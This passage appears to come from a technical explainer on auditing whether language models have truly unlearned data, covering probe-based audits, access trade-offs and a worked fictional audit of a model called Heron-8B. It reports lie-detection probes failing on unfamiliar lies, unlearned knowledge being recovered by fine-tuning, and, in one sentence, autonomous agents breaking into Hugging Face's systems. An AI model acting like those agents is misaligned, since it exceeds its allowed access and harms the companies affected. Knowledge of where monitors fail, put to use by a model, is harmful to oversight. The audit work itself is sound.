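An auditor who has activations from the model before and after unlearning can also use the method in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026). The auditor trains a pair of linear probes, one on each model, to recognise texts from the forget set, and requires the two to agree. This gives a lower estimate of the information that both models' activations contain, and models with more of this shared information were more vulnerable to attacks. However, the probes detect whether a text belongs to the forget set, and they might succeed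 just because the model represents the text's subject.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these resources can replace another. None of their three tasks involved hidden knowledge. The closest was detecting lies in the replies of four large language models. They trained probes with different amounts of access and data, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

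| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding one layer of activations thus helped slightly more than using thirty times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. In another task, estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, data and computing power mattered more than access, because the outputs already contained the information.

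These trade-offs hold only if the activations contain what the auditor is looking for. If an unlearned model never computes the answer, a probe won't find it with more layers or more questions. Even with full access, the lie probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues did not vary whether auditors could change the weights, the kind of access that matters most for dormant knowledge.

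Auditors may get far less access than any of these tests require. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

### A worked audit report

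Suppose a developer has made a fictional model, Heron-8B, unlearn a confidential maintenance manual for a locomotive. The auditor has 2,000 four-option questions about part numbers and settings, and no question helps with guessing the answer to another. She has access to the original model, the unlearned model and an earlier checkpoint from before the model read the manual. The original answers 71% of the questions correctly and the unlearned model 26%. The unlearned model's score on questions about other machines has fallen by only one point, so the unlearning has not broken the model in general.

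**Negative probe.** She trains linear probes on 800 questions, picks the best layer on another 200 and tests on the remaining 1,000. The probe scores 68% on the original model, 25% on the earlier checkpoint and 26% on the unlearned model. The last figure has a 95% interval of about 23% to 29%. She may write:

> At the layer we tested, our linear probe found the right option on plainly worded questions 68% of the time in the original model and 26% of the time in the unlearned model. Guessing scores 25%, so the probe lost at least nine tenths of its accuracy above guessing. We can't tell from this result whether the weights still hold the manual.

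She can't report that the model no longer knows the manual, or even that its activations contain no answers, because she tested only one kind of probe on one kind of prompt.

**Failed prompting.** She tries 20 prompts, including the manual's own text up to each fact, other languages, broken spellings and irrelevant paragraphs before the question. Four of them don't work on the original model either, so she discards them. She picks the best of the other 16 on half of the questions and scores it on the other half, where the unlearned model gets 27%, with an interval of 24% to 30%. She may write:

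> We tested 16 prompts that bring out the manual's contents in the original model. The best of them did not measurably improve on guessing in the unlearned model. Users who can only send these kinds of prompts are unlikely to get the answers.

The report should list the prompts, because the finding applies only to them and to similar ones. It is little evidence of what someone who can change the weights could recover, as the quick reversal of RMU on Zephyr-7B showed.

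**Failed fine-tuning.** She fine-tunes the unlearned model on three kinds of unrelated text, with four learning rates each, and its score never exceeds 28%. Then she trains all three models on 1,000 of the manual's facts and tests them on the other 1,000. The original scores 72%, the unlearned model 33% and the earlier checkpoint 32%. The one-point difference between the last two has an interval of about −3 to +5 points, and the gap between the original and the checkpoint is 40 points. She may write:

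> After training on half of the facts, the unlearned model did about as well on the other half as a model that had never read the manual. Our training recovered at most about an eighth of the performance gap between that model and the original. We found no evidence, at the training lengths and learning rates listed here, that the weights still hold the manual.

This is the strongest of the three statements, but it does not imply that the developer removed the manual, because the unlearning method may have hidden each fact separately.

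If the unlearned model had instead scored 60% after this training, the auditor would write that it had recovered about 70% of the difference, and that its weights had therefore kept much of the manual. What she wrote about the probe and the prompts would still be correct.
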